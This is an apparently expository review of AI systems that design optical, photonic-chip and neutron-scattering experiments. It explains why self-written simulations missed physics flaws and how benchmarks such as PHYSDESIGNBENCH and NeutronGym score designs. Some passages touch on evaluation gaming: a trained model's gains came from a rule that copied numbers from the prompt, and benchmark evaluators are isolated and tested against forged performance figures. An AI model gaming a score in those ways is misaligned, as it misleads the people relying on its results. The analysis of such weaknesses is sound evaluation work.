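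For Alice's measurement, Aṇubuddhi drew a 50:50 beam splitter followed by two polarising beam splitters and four detectors. Physicists in Innsbruck had already used this arrangement, and *On Bell measurements for teleportation*, by Lütkenhaus, Calsamiglia and Suominen, lists what each combination of clicks reveals. In two of the Bell states, the photons have different polarisations. They leave the beam splitter on opposite sides in one state and on the same side in the other, so two detectors click and the pair identifies the state.

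The other two Bell states both combine the possibility that both photons are horizontally polarized with the possibility that both are vertically polarized, and they differ only in the sign between these possibilities. Identical photons leave a beam splitter through the same output, as in the Hong-Ou-Mandel effect, so both reach the same detector whether the sign is plus or minus, and the detectors cannot reveal the sign.

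The four states are equally likely in teleportation, so the analyser identifies the state in half of the attempts. Wave plates can change which two states it recognises, but the success rate stays at 50 percent, according to *Bell-state measurement and quantum teleportation using linear optics* (2013). Calsamiglia and Lütkenhaus, in *Maximum efficiency of a linear-optical Bell-state analyzer*, proved that no fixed arrangement of beam splitters and phase shifters can do better without extra photons. Olivo and Grosshans, in *Investigating the optimality of ancilla-assisted linear optical Bell measurements* (2018), describe how the rate can approach 100 percent with increasingly complex states of extra photons. Kim, in *Quantum Teleportation with a Complete Bell State Measurement*, reports distinguishing all four states experimentally with four nonlinear crystals. Aṇubuddhi's analyser has neither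 extra photons nor nonlinear crystals.

The simulation identified all four states, each in a quarter of the attempts, because its code applied an ideal measurement instead of sending photons through the beam splitter. Rithvik mentions the substitution but says it does not undermine the result, and describes the analyser as making a complete Bell measurement. Rithvik also calculates that Alice's detectors, which are 70 percent efficient, would detect both photons in 49 percent of attempts. Alice could identify the state in only half of those, or 24.5 percent of attempts.

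This limit would not ruin the experiment. *Experimental teleportation of quantum entanglement with an optimal linear optics Bell-state analyzer* reports successful teleportation with an analyser that recognises two states. Bob's equipment could even be simpler. Both states that Alice can recognise require him to swap horizontal and vertical polarisation, so a fixed wave plate could replace one of his two electrically switched crystals.

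Two entries in the parts list are more serious problems. The first is the single "Type-I" crystal that the plan relies on for entangled pairs. Such a crystal gives every pair the same polarisation, so Aṇubuddhi's own hyperentangled source uses two, one for horizontal pairs and one for vertical. Unless the entry stands for two crossed crystals, Alice and Bob share no polarisation entanglement and cannot teleport anything.

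The photon to be teleported comes from a 1-milliwatt laser behind an attenuator that blocks 99.999 percent of the light. At 810 nanometres, the laser emits about 4 × 10^15 photons a second, so about 4 × 10^10 get through. That is about 40 photons in each 1-nanosecond coincidence window, though a polariser further on might halve the number. The experiment needs far fewer than one photon per window. According to Rithvik's own figures, detectors of this type saturate at 10^6 to 10^7 counts a second.

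### Key distribution at the wrong wavelength

In BB84, Alice sends Bob photons polarised horizontally, vertically or along one of two diagonals. Bob randomly chooses to measure each photon in either the horizontal-vertical basis or the diagonal basis. Alice and Bob then keep the bits for which his basis matched hers. An eavesdropper who measures the photons on the way disturbs some of them, which causes errors that Alice and Bob can detect.

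Aṇubuddhi's design sends 850-nanometre light through 10 kilometres of fibre with a loss of 0.2 decibels per kilometre. The total loss is 2 decibels, so 10^(−2/10), or 63.1 percent, of the light arrives. The simulation used this figure.

A loss of 0.2 decibels per kilometre is correct for standard fibre at 1550 nanometres, as *Practical challenges in quantum key distribution* (2016) confirms. At 800 nanometres the loss is about 2 decibels per kilometre, according to the review *Quantum Cryptography*. Over ten kilometres, that adds up to 20 decibels, so 1 percent of the light arrives. The loss at 850 nanometres may be somewhat lower, but even at 1.5 decibels per kilometre, only 3 percent would arrive.

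The simulation started with 10,000 photons and kept 2,197 bits after comparing bases. Rithvik notes that this agrees with a theoretical rate of 22.08 percent, but both figures are based on 63.1 percent transmission. At 1 percent transmission, about 35 bits would remain.

The extra loss also makes the key insecure. The dimmed laser emits an average of 0.1 photons per pulse, and about 0.47 percent of pulses contain two or more. An eavesdropper can keep one photon from each of these pulses and pass on the rest, learning the bit without causing an error. *Security Aspects of Practical Quantum Cryptography* (Brassard, Lütkenhaus and colleagues) shows that high losses let the eavesdropper learn the whole key this way. The eavesdropper blocks every single-photon pulse, sends the others on through a channel with less loss, and still gives Bob as many detections as he expects.

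With 63 percent transmission and 70 percent efficient detectors, Bob would expect to detect something in about 4 percent of the pulses, and multi-photon pulses are too rare to supply that many detections. He would expect only 0.07 percent with 1 percent transmission, which the multi-photon pulses are more than enough to supply. For this design, the condition Brassard and colleagues derive requires a transmission above about 7 percent.

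Rithvik acknowledges that the simulation leaves this attack out. The omission looks fairly harmless at 63 percent transmission, but at 1 percent the attack determines whether the key is secret. Physicists have since found a defence, which *Beating the PNS attack in practical quantum cryptography* develops. Alice mixes in decoy pulses of different brightness, which help her and Bob detect the attack, but the design includes no decoys.

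Changing the laser to 1550 nanometres would fix the loss, but the detectors might have to change as well. The efficient photon counters available near 800 nanometres use silicon, which is transparent above 1000 nanometres.

The polarisation-maintaining fibre in the plan is also the wrong type. Despite its name, it preserves only two perpendicular polarisations, and all others change quickly as the light travels. *Quantum Cryptography* therefore calls it "completely unsuitable" for key distribution that encodes information in the polarisation of photons.

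If the horizontal and vertical photons arrived intact but the diagonal ones arrived scrambled, half of the diagonal bits would be wrong, for an overall error rate of 25 percent. An eavesdropper who measured every photon caused almost exactly this rate in the simulation, so Alice and Bob would have to throw the key away even if nobody was listening.

### Two lasers with no level in common

In electromagnetically induced transparency, a strong coupling laser makes a gas transparent to a weak probe laser. In the "lambda" scheme that Aṇubuddhi's design is meant to use, each laser connects a different lower energy level of the atom to the same excited level. The two ways of reaching that level cancel, so the atoms stop absorbing the probe.

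The design's probe laser has a wavelength of 795 nanometres and lifts rubidium atoms from the lower level F=2 to the excited level 5P1/2. The coupling laser, at 780 nanometres, lifts atoms from the lower level F=1 to a different excited level, 5P3/2. Because the lasers share no level, the two excitations cannot cancel. The simulation, however, has only three levels, and both lasers connect to the same excited one.

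The laser frequencies confirm the mismatch. *A practical guide to electromagnetically induced transparency in atomic vapor* (2022) describes the lambda scheme as a two-photon transition between two spin states of the same electronic level. For such a transition, the laser frequencies have to differ by the gap between those states, which is 6.8 gigahertz in this isotope of rubidium. Lasers at 780 and 795 nanometres differ in frequency by about 7 terahertz, roughly a thousand times that gap.

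The design scored 4 because of a different mistake, the rubidium density. Rithvik expects the simulation to show textbook transparency at the right density, and considers the design viable with proper parameters. But the corrected simulation would still contain the shared level, so the rejected design could wrongly pass. In the laboratory, the coupling laser would probably make the gas more opaque, because it would excite atoms out of F=1 and many of them would fall back into F=2, where they would absorb the probe.

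The experimenter could get the lambda scheme by tuning both lasers close to 795 nanometres and 6.8 gigahertz apart, but their wavelengths would then differ by only 0.014 nanometres. The design combines the beams with a mirror that reflects one colour and transmits the other, and it keeps the coupling light off the detector with a filter 3 nanometres wide. Neither the mirror nor the filter would work with wavelengths this close, so the experimenter would have to combine and separate the beams another way, for instance by polarisation.

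### Why the simulations missed these flaws

Sorted by the part of the plan they affect, the flaws are:

| Design | Component selection | Geometric layout | Quantitative prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Franson interferometer | Coincidence window too long for the paths | Path difference too short for the window | Visibility 70.6%; at most 50% as designed |
| Teleportation | One crystal where two are needed; attenuator too weak | Analyser recognises two Bell states, not four | All four outcomes identified, 25% each |
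| Key distribution | Wrong type of fibre; wavelength unsuited to the distance | None found | Transmission 63%; about 1% as designed |
| Induced transparency | Coupling laser at the wrong wavelength | None found | Transparency expected once the density is right |

Every design has at least one fault in its choice of parts, yet three of them scored 9. This counts against Rithvik's conclusion that a high score reliably indicates a correct structure.

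Each of the four simulations started from a mistaken assumption, so it could not test that assumption. In three, the code started from the physics that the parts were meant to produce: a state without early-late pairs, a perfect Bell measurement, and an atom with a shared excited level. In the fourth, of the key distribution system, the code used the loss figure in the parts list.

Corrections like this count against the code in the alignment score, because one of the criteria is that the parameters match the design. Code that gave 850-nanometre light its true loss of about 2 decibels per kilometre would have been more accurate but would have matched the design less well.

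Checking that each value falls in a realistic range would not have helped much either, because the mistakes lie in the combinations of values. Light of 850 nanometres is a reasonable choice for a photon experiment, and 0.2 decibels per kilometre is a normal loss for fibre. A path difference of 30 millimetres and a window of 2 nanoseconds are also individually reasonable.

A simulation that calculated each experiment's results from its parts could have revealed several of these flaws. If the code had calculated arrival times from the path lengths and applied the 2-nanosecond window, the early-late pairs would have appeared in the counts. Simulating the two photons' passage through the beam splitters in Alice's analyser would have reproduced the pattern of clicks that Lütkenhaus and colleagues list. A model of rubidium with all the levels that the lasers address would have shown that the probe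 and coupling lasers share no level. Fibre loss, however, is an input, so the code would have needed a table of losses by wavelength.

A specialist would probably notice most of the faults, but the expert review Rithvik advises mainly covers the numerical predictions. A reviewer checking those for the Franson interferometer would have found that the simulated visibility of 70.6 percent nearly matched the paper's theoretical value of 70.7 percent.

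## Rule checks on the geometry of a layout

Rithvik says that the angles in Aṇubuddhi's drawings of the optical table "may not be optically precise", but that the choice of parts and the beam connections are correct. The designs rechecked above show that the parts can be wrong too. Even with the right parts, a beam that leaves a mirror in the wrong direction never reaches the next part.

Rithvik adds that the simulation code tests the physics independently of the drawings. But the code can't check the angles unless it uses them, and the Hong-Ou-Mandel simulation, for example, assumed that the two beams overlap well at the beam splitter.

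A person building the experiment would turn each mirror until the beam went where it should, but a robot that reads positions and angles from a file needs them to be nearly right from the start. A program can check a layout without simulating the experiment by applying explicit rules: every part must be inside the workspace, no two parts may overlap, nothing may block a beam, and each part must connect to the right neighbours.

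### What a small angle does to a beam

A mirror that is 1 degree off turns the beam by 2 degrees, and after 500 millimetres the beam has moved sideways by 500 × tan 2°, or 17 millimetres. A 25-millimetre mirror, like the fixed one in Aṇubuddhi's Michelson interferometer, extends 12.5 millimetres from its centre, so the beam misses it. The middle of the beam stays on such a mirror only if the first mirror's error is below about 0.7 degrees.

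In an interferometer, the two beams also have to overlap. Aṇubuddhi's Michelson sends beams 3 millimetres wide to a screen 50 millimetres across. If one beam arrives 17 millimetres to the side, both still land on the screen, but the experimenter sees two separate spots without fringes. At a distance of 500 millimetres, the spots overlap only if the mirror is within about 0.17 degrees of the correct angle.

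When the beams overlap but cross at a slight angle, they form stripes whose spacing equals the wavelength divided by the angle in radians. At 633 nanometres and 1 milliradian, the spacing is 0.63 millimetres. A mirror misaligned by half a milliradian, about 0.03 degrees, is enough to produce that angle. The stripes are easy to see on a screen and cause no problem there. But a detector 0.63 millimetres wide always collects one full bright-and-dark cycle, so its reading stays the same as the mirror moves. A detector 1 millimetre wide keeps about 20 percent of the contrast.

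A simple rule would catch the larger errors, because the positions of the parts before and after a flat mirror determine its angle. Suppose a beam starts at (0, 0), meets a mirror at (300, 0) and should continue to a part at (315, 400), all in millimetres. The beam has to turn by 87.9 degrees, so the mirror's surface has to be at half that angle, 43.9 degrees. If the drawing shows a standard 45 degrees, the beam passes 15 millimetres from the centre of the part, beyond the edge of a 25-millimetre optic. Turning a beam splitter doesn't correct the path of the transmitted beam, which goes more or less straight on at any angle, so a part that isn't on that line has to move.

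### OptoMate's layouts

*AI-Driven Robotics for Optics* (Uddin, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) describes OptoMate, a system from MIT that takes a request in plain English and builds the experiment with a robot arm. One language model writes the layout and another turns it into commands for the arm.

The layout is a list in which each entry gives a part's identifier, its x and y coordinates in centimetres and its orientation in degrees. The first entry describes the incoming laser beam. Every part has the same fixed height, which makes the problem two-dimensional, so the list cannot describe a beam that changes height or a mirror that tilts slightly forward. A forward tilt spoils fringes as easily as a turn to the side.

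The training data came from only four reference layouts, one each for a Michelson interferometer, a Mach-Zehnder interferometer, a Hong-Ou-Mandel interferometer and a 4f system, which uses two lenses to relay an image or clean up a beam. A program made many variants of each by moving, scaling, rotating and reflecting the whole layout. It kept the variants that obeyed four rules:

1. Every part lies within the robot's reach, a circle of 61 centimetres' radius.
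2. No part touches the robot's own base, a circle of 15 centimetres' radius.
3. The parts, in housings that measure 7.5 by 6.4 centimetres, do not overlap.
4. No beam inside the setup crosses the robot's base.

For the beam rule, the program draws a line between every pair of parts, whether or not light travels between them. This cautious approach will reject some layouts that would have worked. The rules do not cover a part that blocks the beam between two others. A variant would normally inherit clear paths from its reference, but shrinking a layout brings the parts closer together without shrinking their housings, which could then block a beam.

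In another step, Uddin and colleagues generated requests to go with the layouts, some as general as "Give me a Mach-Zehnder interferometer" and others with exact positions or beam angles. They then trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on the pairs of requests and layouts. None of these steps needed an optical simulation.

New layouts from the trained model must obey the same four rules. As Uddin and colleagues point out, this doesn't guarantee that the laser beam gets through, because a part can fit but face the wrong way. A second check therefore tests whether some combination of moving, scaling, rotating and reflecting can match the new layout to the reference for that type of experiment, within a tolerance. If none can, the layout goes back to the model for another attempt.

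Matching a layout to a reference works only for experiments that somebody has already laid out. A Michelson interferometer with one arm much longer than the other would fail the check because it is not a scaled copy of one with equal arms, even if its laser were coherent enough for the experiment to work.

A layout can also match the reference but not work. In a 4f system for cleaning a beam, a lens focuses the light through a pinhole, and the lens's focal length determines where the pinhole has to be. Enlarging the layout by 20 percent keeps its shape the same as the reference, but if the lens still has a focal length of 100 millimetres, the pinhole is now 20 millimetres past the focus. A beam that started 3 millimetres wide is 0.6 millimetres wide there, and a small pinhole would block most of it.

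### Success rates and the robot's own errors

Uddin and colleagues tested the model on newly generated requests. Averaged over the four types of setup, more than 80 percent of its layouts were valid before any correction. They also tested GPT-4o, with and without examples, and DeepSeek-R1 with step-by-step reasoning. Those models generally put parts within 1 millimetre and 0.1 degrees of where the user had asked, but failed to build a valid setup around them. Both models were available in 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The tests covered only the four types of experiment in the training data, so the 80 percent figure is a success rate for placing familiar arrangements in new positions.

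The robot built two of the four, the Michelson and the 4f system. Cameras read a marker on each part's housing, the arm set the part down on a magnetic base, and the cameras checked its placement. If the part was more than 0.5 millimetres off, the arm placed it again. The arm's manufacturer gives a repeatability of 0.1 millimetres, but Uddin and colleagues measured about 0.5 millimetres and 0.2 degrees in their setup.

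An error of 0.2 degrees in one mirror of a Michelson interferometer would give stripes 0.09 millimetres apart at 633 nanometres. Without further adjustment, even a perfect layout would have been useless for most detectors. The robot picked up a tool with two motorised Allen keys, fitted them into the adjustment screws on the mirror mounts and turned them while a camera watched the beams. The system blocked one arm of the interferometer at a time so that it could centre each beam separately. This brought the angles to within an arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree), at which the stripes are more than a millimetre apart. The camera then recorded a stable interference pattern.

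The alignment step would have corrected small errors in the layout along with the robot's own. The pattern is good evidence that the layout was close enough for alignment to succeed, but we can't infer from it how accurate the planned angles were.

### Two checks from chip design

A photonic chip guides light through waveguides, which are narrow strips of material such as silicon. Nobody can realign the chip's optical parts after it is made, so designers check the layout thoroughly before a factory, or foundry, makes it. *PyCells for an Open Semiconductor Industry* (2016) describes the two kinds of check they use, both of which come from electronics.

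A design-rule check compares the drawn shapes with the manufacturer's limits, such as the minimum width of a strip or the minimum gap between two layers. Advanced processes have between 10,000 and 50,000 such rules (Alloatti, Wade and colleagues, *Photonics design tool for advanced CMOS nodes*, 2015). Foundries expect a layout without violations (*Accelerating Photonic Integrated Circuit Design*, 2025).

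In a layout-versus-schematic check, a program identifies the devices and connections from the drawn shapes and compares them with those in the circuit diagram. If the designer swaps two waveguides by mistake, the layout may still pass every design rule, but it won't match the diagram.

If the waveguides are also swapped in the diagram, the two lists match and the layout passes. Aṇubuddhi's alignment score has the same weakness, since it also compares two descriptions of one plan. But the chip check gives an exact, repeatable answer, while the alignment score depends on a language model's judgement.

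These checks suit photonics less well than electronics. Electronic layouts consist mostly of horizontal and vertical edges, while waveguides curve. *OptiClear* (2026) reports that foundries' rule sets don't always check curvature explicitly. One open rule set, SiEPiC, limits curvature indirectly by checking distances again wherever two edges meet at less than 80 degrees.

A bend that a foundry can make may still leak light. In *Autonomous agentic design for photonics*, Kharel, Khavasi and colleagues (2026) had an agent improve a waveguide bend with a fixed radius of 12 micrometres. It took an optical simulation to show that the original circular bend lost 10 percent of the light and the agent's reshaped version lost 2.5 percent.

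Rules give an agent quick, unambiguous feedback. On a chip with 32 electrical connections, Kharel and colleagues started from an automatic wiring layout with 192 violations: 30 wires that cut through heaters and 162 places where wires crossed. The agent switched to a method that routes all the wires together, reassigned some of the contacts and widened the row of contact pads. After 27 rounds, which took 2 minutes and 25 seconds, no violations remained. The same job takes a person two to three hours. The agent had written the checks itself, following instructions to flag those two faults, so the result does not rule out other faults.

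Kharel and colleagues use "design-rule check" for any pass-or-fail constraint, including some that concern physics. In their work on a modulator, a device that encodes data in light, these checks rejected designs with electrically isolated pockets of silicon before any simulation ran. *OPTIAGENT* (2026) applies the idea to lenses. A lens design must begin with an object and end with an image, with exactly one aperture stop between them. It must also give a curvature, thickness and material for every surface. A design that breaks any of these rules scores zero, and the program never evaluates its optics.

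### PhIDO's circuits from text

In *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation*, Sharma, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested how often language models' designs lead to a valid chip layout. In their system, PhIDO, a language model interprets a written request, chooses from a catalogue of 34 adjustable components, sets their parameters and connects them. Conventional software then places the components, routes the waveguides, runs design-rule checks and simulates the circuit for the user to assess.

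The researchers gave seven models 102 requests, five times each, and reviewed every result by hand. They counted an attempt as a success if it produced a valid circuit diagram and layout, regardless of how well the circuit performed or whether it met a commercial foundry's rules.

For single devices, the best model, OpenAI's o1, succeeded at least once in five tries on 91 percent of requests. Across all requests with up to 15 components, o1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 succeeded on 56 to 58 percent within five tries and 44 to 47 percent on a single try. No model succeeded on more than one of the nine requests that needed between 16 and 112 components. The figures are slightly inflated because the researchers had rewritten 22 ambiguous requests after an early model kept failing on them.

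The table gives the point at which single attempts failed on the 60 requests with 3 to 15 components, in rounded percentages.

| First failure | o1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpreting the request | 21% | 27% | 28% |
| Choosing components | 18% | 11% | 18% |
| Connecting them | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| Setting parameters | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Placing and routing | 21% | 19% | 14% |
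| No failure | 30% | 34% | 31% |

All three models failed most often at interpreting the request. They miscounted components, connected them wrongly, or split an interferometer into separate parts and put its phase shifters outside it. Joyce Poon, who supervised the project, said in AIP's *Creating an AI-driven tool to automate photonic circuit design* (2026) that the models don't fully understand the hierarchy of the circuit the designer wants. But some of the failures came from GPT-4o, an older model that PhIDO used to put Gemini's output into a standard format. Sharma and colleagues traced 46 percent of that pair's interpretation failures to GPT-4o's output.

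The failures in placing and routing come from conventional software. Sharma and colleagues tested that software separately on 118 circuits with correct diagrams, and it routed only 74. A newer version that also tried rotating the components routed 109. Repeated attempts help less with these failures than with a language model's errors. With five tries per request, interpretation failures for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 12 percent, while placing and routing failures rose to 32 percent and became the main obstacle. A rejected layout may therefore reflect a weak routing program rather than a bad plan.

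PhIDO's results also come from 2025 models. Among the 2026 models that Momeni and colleagues tested, geometry violations ranged from none in GPT-6 Astra's final designs to 87.5 percent of tasks for one configuration of GLM 5.3 Flash.

### Fit and connection without function

Checking whether two parts overlap, or whether a layout has the same connections as its diagram, gives an exact answer and needs no model of the physics, but the answer is only as good as the shapes and rules used. For example, OptoMate's housings are 7.5 centimetres long but 9.9 centimetres from corner to corner. Two housings with their centres 8 centimetres apart fit if they are parallel but collide if their corners point at each other. A rule that compared only the distance with the length would miss the collision.

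A layout with two parts in the same place cannot be built, so a rejection on those grounds is final. A pass is much weaker evidence that the design will do what the user wants. The Franson interferometer whose paths were too similar in length for its coincidence window would fit on a table and connect correctly. In a similar failure from PhIDO, the request specified interferometers with a path difference of 100 micrometres, but the design kept the catalogue's default of 20. Both versions can be manufactured and have identical connections, but the output peaks of the 20-micrometre version would be five times as far apart in wavelength as the user wanted. A reviewer can catch this by reading the request, and a rule can too if it includes the requested value.

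Rules also normally use the planned positions, which no builder achieves exactly. A program could shift every part at random by the robot's measured errors and count how often the beam still lands on the next part. That would be a useful test for a simple beam path, but interference depends on much smaller distances. The dip in Aṇubuddhi's Hong-Ou-Mandel simulation is 437 femtoseconds wide, and light travels 0.13 millimetres in that time. A robot that places parts to within half a millimetre could easily miss it. The experimenter finds the dip by scanning a delay stage, which changes the length of one path in steps of 0.1 micrometres in Aṇubuddhi's design. A plan without the stage could still pass the geometry checks, because its parts would fit on the table and its beams would reach both detectors.

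## Benchmarks scored by a fixed physics simulator

Checking whether a layout that fits and connects will also work requires physics. Aṇubuddhi's simulations could not settle this, because the system wrote the code itself and could assume the result that the parts were supposed to produce. In some benchmarks, experts write the simulator and set the pass mark. The agent submits a design, and the simulator computes what the design does. Such a simulator would show poor fringes for the Franson interferometer with its overlong coincidence window, provided it tracks when photons arrive.

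EngDesign, a 2025 benchmark, uses simulators from each engineering field to score language models' designs. According to Momeni and colleagues, only some of its tasks involve several kinds of physics that affect each other, as when a heater warms the optical part next to it. In PHYSDESIGNBENCH, which they released in November 2026, 14 of the 16 open-ended tasks combine optics, electricity and heat.

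### How PHYSDESIGNBENCH tests a design

The benchmark has 26 tasks. In the 16 open-ended ones, the agent gets a description of what a device should do and chooses its own design. In the other 10, it gets a published paper about a device and must rebuild the device and match or beat the reported performance. Every task is about a component, device or circuit on a photonic chip, such as a filter, a beam splitter, a modulator or a coupler between a fibre and the chip. The tasks cover only part of an experiment, because the light source and materials are fixed and the agent never has to choose a detector or plan a measurement.

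In one task, the agent has to design a circuit that sorts four wavelengths of light, 2 nanometres apart, into four outputs. Each channel has two ring-shaped waveguides that pick out its wavelength, and each ring has its own heater for tuning. The agent has to arrange the rings, heaters and wiring so that every channel is within 0.15 nanometres of its target wavelength and loses no more than half its light, and every ring stays within 5 kelvin of 300 kelvin. Moving a heater to correct one channel can disturb the channel next to it.

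The agent and the evaluator run in separate containers, which are isolated computing environments, so the agent can't read or change the evaluator's code. On an open-ended task, the agent has two hours and up to 40 test runs, each of which returns the faults found and the simulated performance. At the end, the evaluator receives only the design file. It rebuilds the device from that file, applies up to 51 named checks and simulates the device again. It ignores any plots, spectra or scores the agent produced.

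The checks include the design-rule and connectivity checks described earlier, along with limits on voltage, current and temperature. In one submission that broke no design rule, the connectivity check caught two heaters that each touched three separate metal networks.

A mistake in an evaluator would mislead every agent, so Momeni and colleagues tested the evaluators too. They submitted a working reference design for each open-ended task, and then designs they had spoiled on purpose: heaters with short circuits, lopsided shapes where the task required symmetry, devices that gave out more light than they took in, and files with forged performance figures. The evaluators rejected the spoiled designs. The researchers also recomputed scores from the raw simulation output for the reference designs whose results they had kept. This is careful verification but not validation, because none of these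 tests involved a measurement on a real device.

### Three measures of success

Momeni and colleagues score the final designs in three ways. With N tasks, the first two measures are simple shares:

Valid submission rate = (tasks with a valid final design) / N

Engineering pass rate = (tasks with a valid final design that reaches at least 95% of every target) / N

A valid design runs without errors and satisfies all the task's rules and operating limits. The targets are the device's main performance goals, such as low loss or a wide enough bandwidth.

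For upper limits, the 5 percent allowance raises the limit, so a maximum loss of 3 decibels becomes 3.16. Because decibels are logarithmic, a 5 percent change in a decibel target can allow a much larger change in the amount of light. Relaxing a leakage limit from −18 to −17.1 decibels, for example, allows 23 percent more unwanted light.

The third measure gives partial credit. Each task has a penalty J, which the agent tries to make as small as possible, and a reference value c. The score for a valid design is

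S = 1 / (1 + J/c)

A perfect design with no penalty scores 1, a design that equals the reference scores 0.5, and an invalid design scores 0. For the open-ended tasks, c is a fixed engineering scale, and for the published devices it is the published performance. The mean normalised score is the average of S over all tasks.

For example, GPT-6 Astra attempted a published waveguide crossing, a structure where waveguides pass through each other on the chip. Here J is the worst loss along any direction. The published reference is 0.040 decibels and the agent's design lost 0.1421 decibels, so S = 1 / (1 + 0.1421/0.040) = 0.220. The reference design loses 0.9 percent of the light and the agent's loses 3.2 percent. Both would carry a signal across the chip, but a circuit with dozens of crossings in a row would need the reference design.

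The same model did much better on the four-wavelength circuit. Its early designs overheated, so it widened the heaters. The sixth test run gave its first valid design, with a penalty of 2.58 (a score of about 0.40). The model then gave the two rings in each pair different sizes to suppress unwanted resonances, and the penalty fell to 0.94. By the sixteenth test run, the penalty was 0.315. A later variant was worse, so the model submitted the sixteenth design. The evaluator rebuilt that design independently and got the same penalty, for a score of 0.846.

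### Most valid designs missed a target

Momeni and colleagues tested 11 configurations, each a model paired with the software that lets it act as an agent. The table shows the three strongest, the two weakest and one in between.

| Configuration | Valid open-ended designs (of 16) | Open-ended passes (of 16) | Published-device passes (of 10) | Mean score, all tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
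| GPT-6 Astra | 16 | 2 | 3 | 0.474 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 2 | 3 | 0.397 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14 | 2 | 3 | 0.395 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 0.321 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash (maximum effort) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.151 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash (high effort) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 |

No configuration passed more than 5 of the 26 tasks. Stronger models were much better at satisfying the rules but only slightly better at reaching all the targets.

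Across all 11 configurations, the pass rates add up to 17 open-ended passes from about 106 valid designs, so about five in six valid designs did not meet their specification. This matters for the layout rule checks discussed earlier, because validity here is a stricter test that includes thermal and electrical limits from simulation.

A device that misses a target can still be useful. A filter that loses 3.3 decibels when the limit is 3, for example, fails the task but still filters light. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 0.5 on nine of the open-ended tasks, so at least seven of its designs were as good as the reference value overall but missed at least one target.

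The pattern was different for the published devices, where all 110 submissions were valid but only 25 passed. They were probably all valid because these tasks involve single components, with no wiring or heaters to get wrong. Most submissions scored below 0.5, which means they were worse than the device in the paper the agent had just read.

Of the 176 open-ended submissions, Momeni and colleagues count 70 as invalid, although their table of accepted designs implies 69. The most common causes were geometric faults and breaches of physical limits, and a design could be invalid for more than one reason. Geometric faults, such as shapes too narrow to make and waveguides that don't connect, affected 14 of 16 designs from the weakest configuration, 8 from Kimi K3.1 Pro and 7 from Muse Wonder. Electrical faults, such as short circuits and wrongly connected heaters, affected 5 of Kimi's designs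 and 6 of Muse Wonder's. Gemini 4 Argon's main problem was breaking physical limits, which 7 of its designs did through faults such as excessive loss or temperature. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had only three invalid designs between them, all of which broke physical limits.

Feedback from the evaluator clearly helps with such faults. GPT-6 Astra got fault reports on 148 test runs and had removed every disqualifying fault by the end. But the feedback only helps an agent that gets far enough to receive it. On one task, Gemini 4 Argon worked out how each heater behaves alone and called the result exact, while the evaluator computes the heat from all thirty sources together. If the agent had written the simulation itself, nothing would have tested that assumption before it went into the answer. The evaluator could have exposed it, but the agent's test runs all stopped at earlier layout checks and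 never reached the heat calculation.

More time and test runs brought a modest gain in the one case the researchers tried. When they raised GLM 5.3 Flash's limits from two hours and 40 test runs to four hours and 60 test runs, its valid open-ended designs rose from three to six and its mean score rose from 0.098 to 0.150. Ten tasks still had no valid design. On a simple waveguide bend, the model used 60 test runs instead of 5 and got a worse score. A stronger model might make better use of the extra time and test runs.

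Scores on a single task also depend partly on luck. In three attempts at the four-wavelength circuit, Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.133, 0.080 and 0.343. With different agent software it scored 0.802. Its average over all 26 tasks hardly changed between the three runs, so the benchmark measures an agent's general level fairly well, but a single success or failure on one device is weak evidence of ability. Most configurations had only one attempt at each task, and Momeni and colleagues advise caution about small differences in rank. They also point out that the benchmark doesn't cover manufacturing or experiments, that evaluators may contain errors even after expert review, and that a design that passes may behave differently when built.

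### Neutron instruments scored by ray tracing

A neutron scattering instrument is closer to a whole experiment than a waveguide is. It guides neutrons from a source to a sample and records where they go. *NeutronGym* (Ding and Do, 2026) had agents design such instruments for McStas, the standard simulator in the field. McStas reads a list of components and their positions, follows simulated neutrons through them one at a time, and calculates what each detector would count. Researchers at neutron facilities already design instruments this way, long before construction.

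Agents place components through a set of 22 tools that reject unknown parts and misspelled settings. The program then grades the design on four levels. The first three require that the design has allowed settings, that a short simulation finishes, and that a full simulation delivers enough neutrons for usable statistics. Only the fourth level compares the instrument's performance with a target.

In a typical task, the agent chooses the entrance width, exit width and coating of a neutron guide, a tube whose walls reflect neutrons. The beam's spot size and spread of angles must both come within 5 percent of the values that a hidden design produced. The program divides the tolerance by the larger of the two errors to get a ratio r, and a design passes if r is above 1. For training, a design that reaches the fourth level earns a reward of

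0.75 + 0.25 × min(r, 2)

A design with a worst error of 4 percent has r = 1.25, so it passes and scores 1.06. A design with a worst error of 10 percent has r = 0.5 and fails, but it still scores 0.875.

Training depended heavily on partial credit. Ding and Do trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with this reward, and its success rate on new guide tasks rose from 11 to 77 percent (69 percent in a second training run). With a reward for passes only, it reached 17 percent. Frontier models passed 98 to 99 percent of the first 100 tasks without this training, so three-number problems like this one are now easy for them.

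Rebuilding a real instrument was harder. Ding and Do gave seven models 16 tasks, most of which required rebuilding a published instrument from a specification sheet. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, succeeded on 7 when it wrote the whole file in one go and on 5 when it used the tools. No model met the target on the one scored task that required an improvement.

Very few of the failures concerned physics. Of 185 failed attempts, 162 never produced an instrument that the simulator could compile, and only 7 produced one that ran properly but gave the wrong readings. The successes are also little evidence that the model understands physics, because the specification sheet lists every component with its position. They show that the model can turn a detailed description into a working simulation, and 32 of the 39 successful rebuilds matched the reference readings exactly. The grading covers only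 beam delivery and omits other aspects of performance, such as how finely an instrument for studying crystals can resolve their structure.

### Tasks that needed no design

A task can fail to test a model's design ability even when the simulator scoring it is correct. Ding and Do found this when reinforcement learning raised their small model's score from 18 to 99 percent on an early version of the guide task. The prompt stated two limits, and a simple rule that copied those numbers into the design passed 96 percent of the time. On the tasks where they compared the two directly, the trained model did no better than the rule.

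Three other kinds of task also failed their tests:

- An earlier guide task compared designs with a starting point that was deliberately too small. Untrained models passed 80 to 93 percent of the time.
- In a task about scattering from a sample, a rule based on numbers in the prompt passed 56 percent of the time. Ding and Do kept this one for evaluation but did not train on it.
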